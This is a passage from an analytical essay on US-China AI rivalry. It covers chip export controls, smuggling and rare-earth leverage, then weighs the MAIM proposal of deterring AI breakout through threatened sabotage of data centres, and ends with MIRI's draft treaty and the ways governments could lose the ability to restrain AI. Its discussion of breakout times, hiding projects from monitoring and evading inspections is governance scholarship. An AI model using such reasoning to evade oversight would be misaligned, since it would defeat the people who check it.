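The American description fits a refusal to sell Nvidia's chips to China better than it fits the controls on other countries' factories and data centres, which are rules for others in the ordinary sense. Washington openly wants to slow Chinese AI, so the two governments disagree less about the aim than about whether general AI capability is a military matter. If AI will decide wars, as Amodei expects, slowing a rival's progress can be both self-defence and containment.

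### Whether the controls slow China

Epoch AI estimates that China has about a fifth as much AI computing power as the United States. The controls cannot explain the whole gap, because American companies also spend much more. But Chinese developers have also blamed the controls. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Moonshot's reported fear of longer gaps between its models also suggests that the controls are limiting Chinese developers.

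Chinese models lag American ones by less than the gap in chips might suggest. If the leading developers' computing power grew fourfold every year and nothing else affected model quality, a country with a fifth of the leader's computing power would be about 14 months behind, twice the average lag of Chinese models. The comparison is crude, because it uses national totals instead of the chips behind each model, but it suggests that Chinese developers have found other ways to keep up. They have rented chips abroad, trained their models on the outputs of American ones and improved their methods. Washington and the American companies are now trying to stop the renting and the copying, so 2027 should be a better test of the controls than any year so far.

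Amodei calls the controls a major contributor to the American lead. That is plausible, but the essay gives no measurement of their effect, and his company, Anthropic, competes with the Chinese companies that the controls restrict.

Smuggling has weakened the controls without defeating them. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security in 2025, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The wide range shows how little anyone knows about the scale of the smuggling. Investigations are also slow. In 2024, the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, and the Justice Department's criminal investigation is still open, ABC News reported.

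Beijing kept the H200s in Hong Kong out of mainland China, and there are more than four times as many of them as Grunewald and Fist's middle estimate for a year of smuggling. For chips of that class, China's own import policy may now be a tighter limit than American law. The American controls still matter for Nvidia's newer and faster chips, which China cannot buy legally.

### Rare earths and the price of a concession

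China controls a bottleneck of its own. It refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, metals used in the strong magnets in cars, missiles and many other machines. In December 2024, a day after BIS extended its controls to memory, Beijing banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, three other materials with military uses. In April 2025 it answered Trump's tariffs by requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Within weeks Ford had to stop work at a factory in Chicago.

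The United States then began to bargain with the chip controls. When Washington let H20 sales resume in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the decision was part of the agreement on magnets. This is the clearest case of the United States trading chips for a concession, and it got relief from Chinese pressure but no promise of restraint in AI.

Beijing also copied the American method. In October 2025, after BIS extended its restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, China announced that foreign firms would need its permission to export goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the value. It planned to review applications separately if the materials were for advanced chips or for AI with military potential. Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff. Three weeks later both governments suspended their new measures for a year. The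 truce now runs to January 10, 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

A halt in China's magnet supply does harm faster than a halt in American chip sales. Factories use up magnets continuously, so they feel a shortage within weeks. Chips keep working for years after delivery, and Washington cannot take back those already sold. China therefore probably has more leverage in a short confrontation. The United States may have more over a decade, since other countries can open mines and refineries sooner than China can reproduce the whole chip industry.

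Chips are also awkward to concede because selling them changes the balance of power. Critics of the H200 licences objected that the chips would strengthen China in every later negotiation, much as Finland feared that the islands Stalin wanted would strengthen him. A concession is also worth something only if the other side wants it, and China's leaders restricted imports of the H200 soon after Trump offered it.

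Using a security measure as leverage in negotiations also makes the security argument for it harder to believe. According to ABC News, Trump suggested in November that Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. Three people told The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). Chinese negotiators may conclude from such reports that enough pressure will loosen the limits.

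### Chinese chips and Chinese distrust

China wanted its own chip industry long before the 2022 export controls. It set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014 and made self-sufficiency a goal of its "Made in China 2025" plan the following year. Chinese companies still preferred Nvidia's products while they could get them. The controls took that choice away and gave domestic chipmakers customers they might not otherwise have won.

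Beijing now protects Chinese chipmakers itself. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Beijing was admitting H200s case by case while domestic chips took over the market. Washington had reportedly allowed each buyer up to 100,000 H200s, but most had to stay outside the mainland.

Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country" in an interview quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Nvidia had billions of dollars at stake, but the case for staying in China does not depend on the company's motives. If Chinese developers build everything on Huawei's chips and software, Washington will have no hub left to control. Farrell and Newman also expected states to look for ways around the hubs that others used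 against them.

For now, China has limited ability to get around the controls. Bessent, an official defending the policy, says Chinese chips are probably "many years behind", and the shortage of fast memory that limits Huawei's output supports his judgement. The controls probably make China more determined to produce its own chips but less able to, because they also cover memory and chipmaking machines. American leverage may therefore last through the next few years, when many people in the industry expect the most dangerous systems to arrive, and then fade.

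The effect on safety proposals is harder to measure. The best evidence is from July 2025, when China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained tracking functions or back doors, which the company denied. At the time, members of Congress wanted AI chips to report their location so that officials could catch smugglers. Chips that reported their location could also help inspectors verify a limit on training runs, but Beijing first encountered the idea as a way to enforce American export law.

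The two subjects become entangled in Amodei's essay, which proposes a coalition of democracies that would coordinate AI safety rules, share chips among its members and deny them to adversaries. Joining would become steadily more attractive and staying outside less so, and Amodei hopes the whole world would eventually join. Gruber would probably have recognised this as go-it-alone power. A Chinese official could easily read the safety rules as a condition for getting chips that Washington had cut off.

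The controls do not necessarily rule out an agreement. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over the November rule, but in the same statement it asked Washington to return to consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Two days later Xi met Trump in Shenzhen as planned. Distrust of American motives should matter little for a hotline, which either side can ignore, but much more for any scheme that puts American hardware or inspectors inside a Chinese data centre.

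## Threats to sabotage a rival's AI projects

Export controls do little to stop an AI project that already has its chips. A government that feared such a project could threaten to disable it instead. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that such threats could keep the peace. Each state would hold back from trying to dominate the others through AI because it would expect them to disable its project. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stand-off in which neither side dares to attack because the other could still destroy it after being attacked.

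### How the threat is supposed to work

Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that the proposal is partly a prediction and partly a recommendation. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict that great powers will sabotage threatening projects whether or not anyone advises it, for the same reason a declining state may start a preventive war. They recommend making the sabotage more orderly, so that each side knows what would provoke it.

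Sabotage could begin with covert interference in a training run. More severe steps include open cyberattacks, physical damage to data centres or their power supply, and finally missile strikes. An escalation ladder, which orders these steps by severity, would give the target chances to back down.

Under MAD, a state deters its rival by threatening to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM it sabotages the rival's project before it is complete. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) therefore rejects some objections that critics take from nuclear strategy. For example, it argues that the victim does not need to know who sabotaged its project, as long as it expects sabotage if it tries again.

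The scheme depends on four premises:

1. Rivals can see a bid for dominance in time.
2. They can stop it.
3. The state making the bid believes that they will.
4. Retaliation for the sabotage stays limited.

Delaney divides the argument differently and estimates the probability of each step, taking China as the saboteur. Delaney sees a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, there is a 60 per cent chance that Chinese sabotage would delay American development by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three steps hold. The figures are personal guesses, but they show how someone can find each step more likely than not and still doubt the overall argument.

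### Whether rivals would notice in time

According to Barnett and Scher, the main condition for stability is that rivals can detect a dangerous project and respond within its breakout time, which is the time a state would need to advance secretly beyond what the others tolerate. If breaking out takes six months, and a rival needs two months to notice, one to decide and one to act, it has two months to spare. If breaking out takes three weeks, the same rival would respond too late, so its threat is useless.

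Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human help. They say most projections allow months or years between that point and superintelligence. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, where Barnett and Scher work, objects that this is about the last point at which anyone could react. A model that is good at ordinary programming is probably good at AI research too, so a state could cross the line by giving existing systems a new task. It could also hand the research over to AI gradually, so that no single step seemed to justify an attack.

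Wildeford notes in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear attack is a much clearer line than progress in AI. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes the related criticism that governments would find it harder to watch each other's progress than the sabotage proposal assumes.

Poor visibility could also lead to attacks on harmless projects. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance in any year that a rival is making a bid for dominance. Intelligence services report a bid 90 per cent of the time when there is one, and 10 per cent of the time when there isn't. The chance that a report is correct is then:

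(0.05 × 0.9)/(0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.32

A government that acted on every report would be wrong about two times in three.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that bad intelligence could cause premature attacks, but they attribute this risk to the race for superintelligence, not to MAIM. They also deny that a red line has to be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems willing to test how destructive it would have to be. The comparison is limited, though, because everyone would notice if the American power grid failed, whereas a change in who does the research inside a data centre might go unnoticed for months.

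### Whether sabotage would stop the project

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that frontier AI projects are currently easy to sabotage. Their data centres are too large and give off too much heat to put underground easily, security at most companies is lax, and the supply of the best chips depends on a few vulnerable firms. Protecting all this would take time and money that a state needs for the AI race.

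MIRI expects sabotage to delay a project rather than end it. Developers save copies of a model during training and can return to one made before the damage. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the machines it could have reached. In the essay's tabletop exercises, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, and both kept developing AI, but more slowly.

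If sabotage only destroys the project, it may not deter a determined state. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for RAND, argued that a state which stops its own programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it might as well try. Suppose that dominance is worth 100 to a state, that the project costs 10 whatever happens, and that it survives sabotage with probability *s*. Going ahead is worth:

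100*s* − 10

This is positive whenever *s* is above 0.1, so sabotage would have to succeed at least 90 per cent of the time to deter the state. Now suppose that rivals who destroy the project also do 40 worth of damage to other things the state values. Going ahead is then worth:

100*s* − 10 − 40(1 − *s*) = 140*s* − 50

The state goes ahead only if *s* is above about 0.36, and sabotage that works two times in three is enough to deter it. MIRI worries that because sabotage is weak, governments will turn to this wider punishment, which is much more likely to start a war.

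Any effect of sabotage would also fade. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that AI advances partly through better methods and chips, and attacks on particular data centres would not stop those improvements. Developers may eventually be able to train frontier models across many small sites. Barnett and Scher add that a victim learns from each attack and repairs the weakness, so saboteurs may run out of ways to attack.

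Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM only has to work for some years, until states can set up something more stable. Even a state that kept racing would have to spend heavily on protection, and it might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to buy time, but it is weaker than the claim that no state would dare to bid for dominance.

### Whether anyone would believe the threat

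Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that either country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A state that reached superintelligence before the attack might also be able to prevent it. Delaney thinks computing power is still concentrated enough for sabotage to work, but notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that were followed by little action. Washington might dismiss another. Small early attacks could make larger threats more believable, but they would also start the conflict.

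China may not want to attack. Karl Mueller, one of Rehman's co-authors, suggests in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that Beijing might let American companies reach artificial general intelligence first, copy their work and try to use it better. Sabotage would then only delay the results Beijing hoped to steal. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control a system belonging to a private company. According to Mazarr, most reports suggest that Chinese experts expect gradual competition and see no moment of great danger approaching.

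Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider shared beliefs essential to MAIM. Each government must think the other sees advanced AI as either extremely dangerous or a route to dominance, because otherwise it has no reason to expect an attack. MAIM can therefore restrain only states that already believe in it, and in a crisis someone may not have heard of it or may not take it seriously.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that security officials in both countries understand the stakes, and that ideas about acceptable behaviour change with circumstances. Mutual assured destruction (MAD) would have sounded absurd in 1930. But nuclear weapons had been used on two cities before anyone had to believe in MAD, and nothing comparable has yet shown governments what superintelligence could do. If governments are convinced only when a project is nearly complete, the threat of sabotage will come too late to deter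 it.

### Whether retaliation would stay limited

Governments are used to cyberattacks, few of which have led to war. But AI is good at finding and repairing software flaws, so Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that the best-protected projects may become hard to sabotage quietly, leaving missiles as the only threat. They describe a government that fires on a data centre in the mistaken belief that its rival is training its most advanced system there, and so risks a nuclear response.

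Delaney notes that the target might see an attack on AI infrastructure as more serious than the attacker intended, because the economy and the armed forces also depend on that infrastructure. Delaney suggests that governments that prefer MAIM to a race build data centres in remote places, away from military bases and cities, so that sabotage would kill fewer people.

Mazarr and the other RAND critics feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side studying the other's projects for signs of a breakthrough. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that an uncontrolled race would be at least as tense. A country with little hope of catching up, such as Russia, might even prefer war if it could neither sabotage the leader nor steal its models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, could not say whether a race or a system of threats carries more risk of nuclear war. They would consider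 deterrence mainly if strong evidence showed that a catastrophe or a rival's dominance was close.

### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. States have attacked nuclear programmes several times, with mixed results.

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. Iraq was fighting Iran at the time and did not retaliate. The political scientist Dan Reiter argued in "Preventive Attacks against Nuclear Programs and the 'Success' at Osirak" (2005) that the raid, often cited as a success, did not delay Iraq's programme much and may have hastened it. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer reached a similar conclusion from Iraqi sources in "Revisiting Osirak" (2011). Before the raid, Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to make a bomb without a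 firm decision to build one. Afterwards Saddam Hussein started a secret weapons programme with far more resources, and by 1991 it was close to success.

Defenders of the raid answer that it closed off the plutonium route and forced Iraq to start again with uranium. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary during the Gulf War, thanked Israel for making that war easier. Both sides may be right, since an attack can destroy one route to a weapon while making the target more determined to find another. Iraq's programme ended only after its defeat in 1991, when UN inspectors dismantled what was left.

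Israel's attack on a Syrian reactor in September 2007 is better evidence for the supporters of sabotage. Syria did not retaliate and is not known to have built another reactor. Israel did not admit the attack for more than ten years, which made it easier for Syria's president to do nothing.

The strikes on Iran that began in June 2025 were much larger. Israel attacked first, and American bombers hit three nuclear sites on June 22. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated one to two years. Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched close to weapons grade. The strikes damaged the programme but made what remained harder to monitor, which would be a serious problem under MAIM because it depends on rivals being able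 to watch each other.

Iraq replaced one visible reactor with hidden work at several sites, and an AI developer could similarly recover from sabotage by moving from one large data centre to many small ones. The developer could also restore a model from a copy kept elsewhere, an advantage Iraq lacked, but replacing destroyed chips would take longer.

None of these targets had nuclear weapons. The closest case involving a great power is China in the early 1960s, which William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson studied in "Whether to 'Strangle the Baby in the Cradle'" (2000). American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites, and during the test-ban talks of July 1963 Harriman tried and failed to interest Khrushchev in the problem. In September 1964, although the United States had thousands of nuclear weapons and China had none, President Johnson and his advisers decided that they would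 rather see China test a bomb than attack it without provocation. China tested one the next month.

China now has several hundred warheads, so an attack would be far more dangerous. It may also be less necessary than supporters of MAIM assume. Fearon argues that AI is unlikely to make any state confident that it could destroy a well-prepared nuclear force, so a nuclear-armed country has less reason to take extreme measures against a rival's AI. But Mueller, Patell and Guest caution that leaders may act on a mistaken belief in a decisive advantage.

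### Keeping projects vulnerable or protecting them

MAIM requires each side to leave its projects open to attack, and Hendrycks and Khoja would treat heavy protection as a sign of hostile intent. Barnett and Scher argue that this would be difficult in practice, because security would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough for a rival government to see what was happening and interfere.

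Mazarr recommends instead that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that each disperse and defend its own. He argues that MAIM is based on a misunderstanding of the Cold War, in which peace depended on both sides being able to survive a first strike and retaliate, not on a standing threat to strike first. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience. They recommend making the American AI industry harder to disrupt and preparing defences against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it.

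The two sides disagree mainly about how superintelligence will arrive. Mazarr expects many small advances, uneven across fields, none of which would let one country dominate the rest. A state would then have time to wait and adapt. Hendrycks and Khoja fear a sudden leap once AI takes over its own development, in which case rivals would fear a well-protected project most. Protection also creates a security dilemma, because a data centre built to survive an attack looks much like one built to complete a bid for dominance. A protected data centre would probably also be harder for inspectors to find and check.

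### A rule that nobody signs

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is hard to classify as either a negotiated rule or an imposed one. Enforcement is unilateral, because there is no written agreement and each state judges for itself whether a rival has gone too far and punishes it. But the restraint is mutual, as it was under the missile limits that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to in 1972.

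Rehman and colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja replied that this description fits a bid for total dominance, and that stopping one is self-defence. The American and Chinese threats are probably best seen as two separate standards, each imposed by one country on the other. They amount to a common rule only if both governments set about the same limit and observe it themselves. Delaney expects that the United States would escalate if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own, but would be more willing to slow down if China did too.

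The two governments would have to talk to reach that point. A threat against a project already under way is also compellence in Schelling's sense, so the target needs to know what to stop and to believe that stopping will end the attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja accept much of this. They say a minimal form of MAIM needs no treaty, but they recommend talks on red lines and measures that let each side check the other's projects. Barnett and Scher also suggest emergency channels and perhaps an agreement not to put data centres in bunkers or on submarines. Such an agreement would keep both sides vulnerable, as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did with the United States and the Soviet Union.

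Hendrycks and Khoja expect threats of sabotage to help produce inspection agreements, because governments will not accept inspections without a strong reason. MIRI finds this circular, because without inspections a state may not know whether its rival has crossed the line that would trigger sabotage, so it cannot easily use the threat to obtain inspections. MIRI would draw the line earlier, at things outsiders can already see, such as advanced chip factories and large concentrations of computing power. This would allow more time to respond but restrict many harmless uses of AI.

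Barnett and Scher observe that a system of threats with close monitoring and fewer data centres would look much like an agreed power to halt AI development. But whether the system was negotiated or imposed would depend on what happened to a state that refused the monitoring. If a rival responded by sabotaging that state's data centres, the monitoring would be imposed, even if the state's own diplomats had helped draft the rules.

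## Who enforces an agreement, and against whom

A government that freely agrees to limit its AI projects can still cheat later, so the parties to a negotiated agreement also need to decide how to respond to cheating. They can decide in the same talks who will judge a breach and who may punish it. Scholars disagree about how much punishment treaties need. Strong states often write rules that they enforce mainly against others.

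### Whether most treaties need punishment

Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue in *On Compliance* that governments seldom break treaties on purpose. Officials usually follow rules out of habit, and states would hardly spend years negotiating promises they expected everyone to ignore. Chayes and Chayes attribute most breaches to unclear wording, a lack of means to comply, or the time it takes to change an economy or an army.

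The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required early-warning radars to stand on the "periphery" of a country. The Soviet Union built some as far as 400 kilometres from its border, and the United States did not react. The radar near Krasnoyarsk, which the Soviets later admitted was a violation, was about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. Four years after the 1987 signing of the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, only about half its members had fully reported their use of the chemicals it restricts, mostly because developing countries lacked the expertise. Even rich states struggle to control private firms. Iraq's nuclear programme bought from suppliers in the United States and West Germany, although both governments restricted such exports.

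Chayes and Chayes recommend managing breaches through consultation, clearer rules and technical help. They compare treaties to speed limits, which work well enough even though police ignore drivers going slightly too fast. American presidents accused the Soviet Union of many treaty violations but did not seriously try to leave the treaties.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, reply that compliance is high because most treaties require little of states. A school orchestra that rehearses less may make no more mistakes than before, but only because it has switched to easier music. Downs and his colleagues call a treaty deep if it makes states act very differently from how they would have acted without it. The SALT II treaty of 1979 was shallow by this standard, since it would have let each side increase its nuclear weapons by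 50 to 70 per cent.

Deeper treaties need stronger punishment because countries gain more by cheating on them. In one of Downs and colleagues' examples, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

The Washington Naval Treaty required much more of its members than SALT II did, and several of them cheated. Japan's cruiser *Atago* was 20 per cent larger than announced. Two American aircraft carriers were about 3,000 tons over the limit for converted ships, but the navy relied on a clause allowing 3,000 extra tons for protection against aircraft and submarines, so that case partly supports Chayes and Chayes.

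Oil tanker regulation is a more useful precedent for AI. From 1954 to 1978, governments tried to limit how much oil ships discharged at sea, with little success. They then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks and let ports detain ships that lacked a certificate. A day's detention cost an operator about $20,000, and almost all tankers complied. The new rule was easier to check, and the penalty was large enough to matter. Rules about AI chips are likewise easier to check than rules about what people do with AI.

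The two accounts suit different agreements. Consultation would probably be enough for a shallow agreement, such as a promise to report AI accidents. A cap on training is deep, and one serious breach might decide the contest. Chayes and Chayes themselves accept that an egregious violation by a major state could destroy a treaty. A cap would still need some management, since the parties would disagree in good faith about questions like what counts as a single training run.

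### Why a longer future can delay a deal

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a long future helps cooperation because a state that cheats loses many years of benefits. Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) showed that a long future also makes agreement harder to reach. States have to agree on terms before they can enforce them, and the longer the terms will last, the more each state gains by holding out for better ones.

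Suppose a state loses 40 units of value by holding out for a year, because the race continues in the meantime, but wins terms worth 20 more a year. Holding out would be foolish if the rule lasted one year, since the state would lose 40 to gain 20, but worthwhile if the rule lasted ten years, since it would gain 200.

The rival may not give way, of course. If it does so with probability *p*, and the rule will last *T* years, holding out is worthwhile when:

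20*T* × *p* > 40, or *p* > 2/*T*

A 20 per cent chance of success is enough to justify holding out over a ten-year rule, and about 7 per cent is enough for a thirty-year rule. The rival can make the same calculation, so both may hold out for years over a rule that each would keep once signed. Fearon thought this could help explain the costly standoffs that often occur in talks on trade and arms control.

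A shorter-term agreement is one possible solution. The 1972 freeze on missile launchers lasted only five years, which may have made it easier for the United States to accept fewer launchers than the Soviet Union. But a short agreement also gives each side less to lose by cheating, and both may expect its terms to become the starting point for the next agreement.

Delay can also become more harmful. If both governments put their loss from a year of racing at 200 instead of 40, holding out for better terms in a ten-year rule would not be worthwhile, even if the rival was certain to give in. Shared alarm about AI could therefore help governments reach an agreement as well as keep it.

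### The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

Two great powers can negotiate a rule with each other and then press weaker states to accept it, and those states often cannot hold out for long. The best-known example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts to the disarmament committee in Geneva in 1967. The treaty let the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them. All other members promised never to acquire any and to accept inspections. In return, they got a right to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

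Coe and Vaynman, in "Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime" (2015), see the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty mainly as collusion between the superpowers. Both wanted to keep other states from getting the bomb, and their pressure would work much better if neither protected the states that the other was trying to stop. Some of the later history fits this account. In the 1970s, American pressure ended plans in South Korea and Taiwan for plants that could have extracted plutonium from used fuel. Serious breaches go to the UN Security Council, where the five states allowed to keep nuclear weapons hold the vetoes. India refused to sign the treaty and called it discriminatory.

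However, many states without nuclear weapons wanted the treaty, because a country that gives up the bomb is safer if its neighbours do the same. Ireland had campaigned for one since 1958, and the UN General Assembly unanimously supported its proposal in 1961. Smaller states also changed the text. Mexico, for example, proposed adding the duty to negotiate on disarmament. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote.

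Both accounts can be true, because the same treaty can be negotiated for one member and close to imposed on another. Ireland got a rule it had asked for, while South Korea gave up a project under pressure from an ally it depended on for defence. Pressure did not always work. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined and built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, left and tested a bomb in 2006, then continued its programme despite UN sanctions.

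### A draft agreement on superintelligence

Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a similar structure for AI in November 2025. Their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would create a coalition led by the United States and China. It would stop progress towards superintelligence until people knew how to build it safely, which could take decades. Its main limits are strict:

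- No one could train a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for its R1 model.
- Training with between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> calculations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored data centre.
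- Members would ban or supervise research that made general AI more capable or AI chips more efficient.

People could keep using existing models. The paper admits that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argues that a cap on training would not last without it. It cites an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year. After five years at that rate, a training run at the limit would achieve as much as one 243 times larger today.

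An Executive Council would govern the coalition. At first its only members would be the United States and China, and it could act only when both agreed. Other countries could recommend amendments, but only the Council could adopt them. It would also appoint the head of the technical body that runs inspections. A state accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself.

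| Suspected state | Who judges | Who can punish | What the suspect can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States or China | The Council, or the other power for itself | The other power, or any other member that dares | Surprise inspections and any ruling against itself |
| Another member | The Council, or any member for itself | The Council, through closer monitoring, loss of chips or a call for sanctions; any member, by force if necessary | Only the choice of inspectors |
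| A state outside the coalition | The Council, or any member for itself | All members, by refusing to sell it AI chips; any member, by force if necessary | Nothing |

The requirement for agreement gives Washington and Beijing the kind of veto that Baruch and Gromyko argued about in 1946. Either government could block a surprise inspection of a data centre in its own country. Each would have to rely on its own intelligence services to judge the other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with the missile limits of 1972. The draft allows this and requires the technical body to give both governments everything it learns.

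A member with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could take what the draft calls "Protective Actions", which include sabotage, seizing chips and bombing data centres. These are supposed to be a last resort, after sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council, unless time is short. The attacker would have to say publicly what would make it stop, and could not seize territory or overthrow the government. Those rules would provide some of the assurance that Schelling thought a coercive threat needed. Other members would promise not to retaliate. But a nuclear power whose data centre had just been bombed might retaliate anyway, and nobody could force it to keep its promise.

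The legal basis is weak too. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack. Chayes and Chayes report that during the Cuban missile crisis, State Department lawyers argued that even Soviet missiles in Cuba were not an armed attack. A training run would be harder to describe as one.

The United States and China would negotiate the agreement and largely impose it on everyone else. Countries that refused to join would lose access to AI chips and could face attack if they tried to build dangerous systems. Members could leave on twelve months' notice, but would first have to give up or disable their large chip clusters and their machines for making advanced chips. Countries that left could still be attacked afterwards.

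The authors argue that no country can be exempt for lack of consent, because superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone. The Non-Proliferation Treaty survived the emergence of several new nuclear powers, but the authors think a single failure with superintelligence could be final. The leading states would also have to give up more under their draft than under that treaty, since the United States and China would have to stop development too. A government in Brazil or India could object that only Washington and Beijing could change the rules it had to accept, and that those two had done most to create the danger the rules were meant to prevent.

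The paper acknowledges that governments are not ready for such an agreement and sketches a gradual path to it. Washington and Beijing would first declare that they would not be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure channels, exchange confidential reports on powerful systems every year and announce large training runs in advance. Limits would follow, along with tests of the inspection methods, and the full agreement would come last. These steps would build experience, but the argument of Downs and colleagues suggests that keeping the easy promises would not show that the two governments would keep the hard ones.

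### How governments could lose the ability to enforce restraint

The gradual path assumes that governments have time. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, examines how they could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they later wanted to. Barnett is one of the four authors of the draft agreement and uses its rules as the model of restraint, so the paper is not independent support for them. It sorts the possible losses by how hard they would be to reverse:

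| Reversing the loss | What could cause it |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better training methods, new kinds of AI, or the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model |
| Difficult | Untracked chips, chip production in many places, training spread across small sites, dependence on AI, or major geopolitical changes |
| Possible | Refusal to admit inspectors, unwillingness to punish, lobbying by AI companies, or tampering with monitoring equipment |

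The creation of a dangerous model would change enforcement the most. Training one may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which governments can find and watch, but running it may take only a few. The largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and nobody knows how to prove that every copy has been deleted. The two governments could no longer reassure each other by inspecting large data centres. They would have to monitor very small ones, and everything that ran on them, worldwide.

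Better methods would have a similar effect more slowly. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. At some point a single consumer chip might be enough to train a dangerous model, and controls based on counting chips would stop working.

Barnett worries less about leaders' willingness to punish violators, because leaders frightened enough to restrain their own companies would probably be frightened enough to stop others. That is plausible for sanctions, but the American decision in 1964 not to attack China's nuclear sites suggests it is less plausible for military force.

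Barnett argues that no clear signal will show when it is too late, because nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many, or can tell before training a model what it will be able to do. The paper therefore recommends acting early with measures that cost fairly little and do not themselves stop AI development. Governments would track chips, keep chip production in a few places, develop monitoring equipment and share information about their data centres. They would also encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips, which would keep most chips in large data centres.

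Keeping chip production concentrated may be the hardest of these to combine with diplomacy. Barnett recommends export controls on chipmaking machines, but Beijing already regards them as containment. The structure of the draft agreement also depends on the United States and China staying far ahead of other countries. If several others could build advanced AI or supply the chips for it, the two governments could no longer settle the rules and expect the rest to follow.

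## What the United States and China have agreed, and how each describes the other's proposals

Since 2024, the United States and China have agreed that people should control the use of nuclear weapons, that officials should hold talks on AI, and that each side should be able to warn the other about serious incidents. They have not agreed to limit any AI system, count each other's chips or admit inspectors. Reports of further agreements mostly rest on what one official said afterwards.

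### Geneva and Lima, 2024

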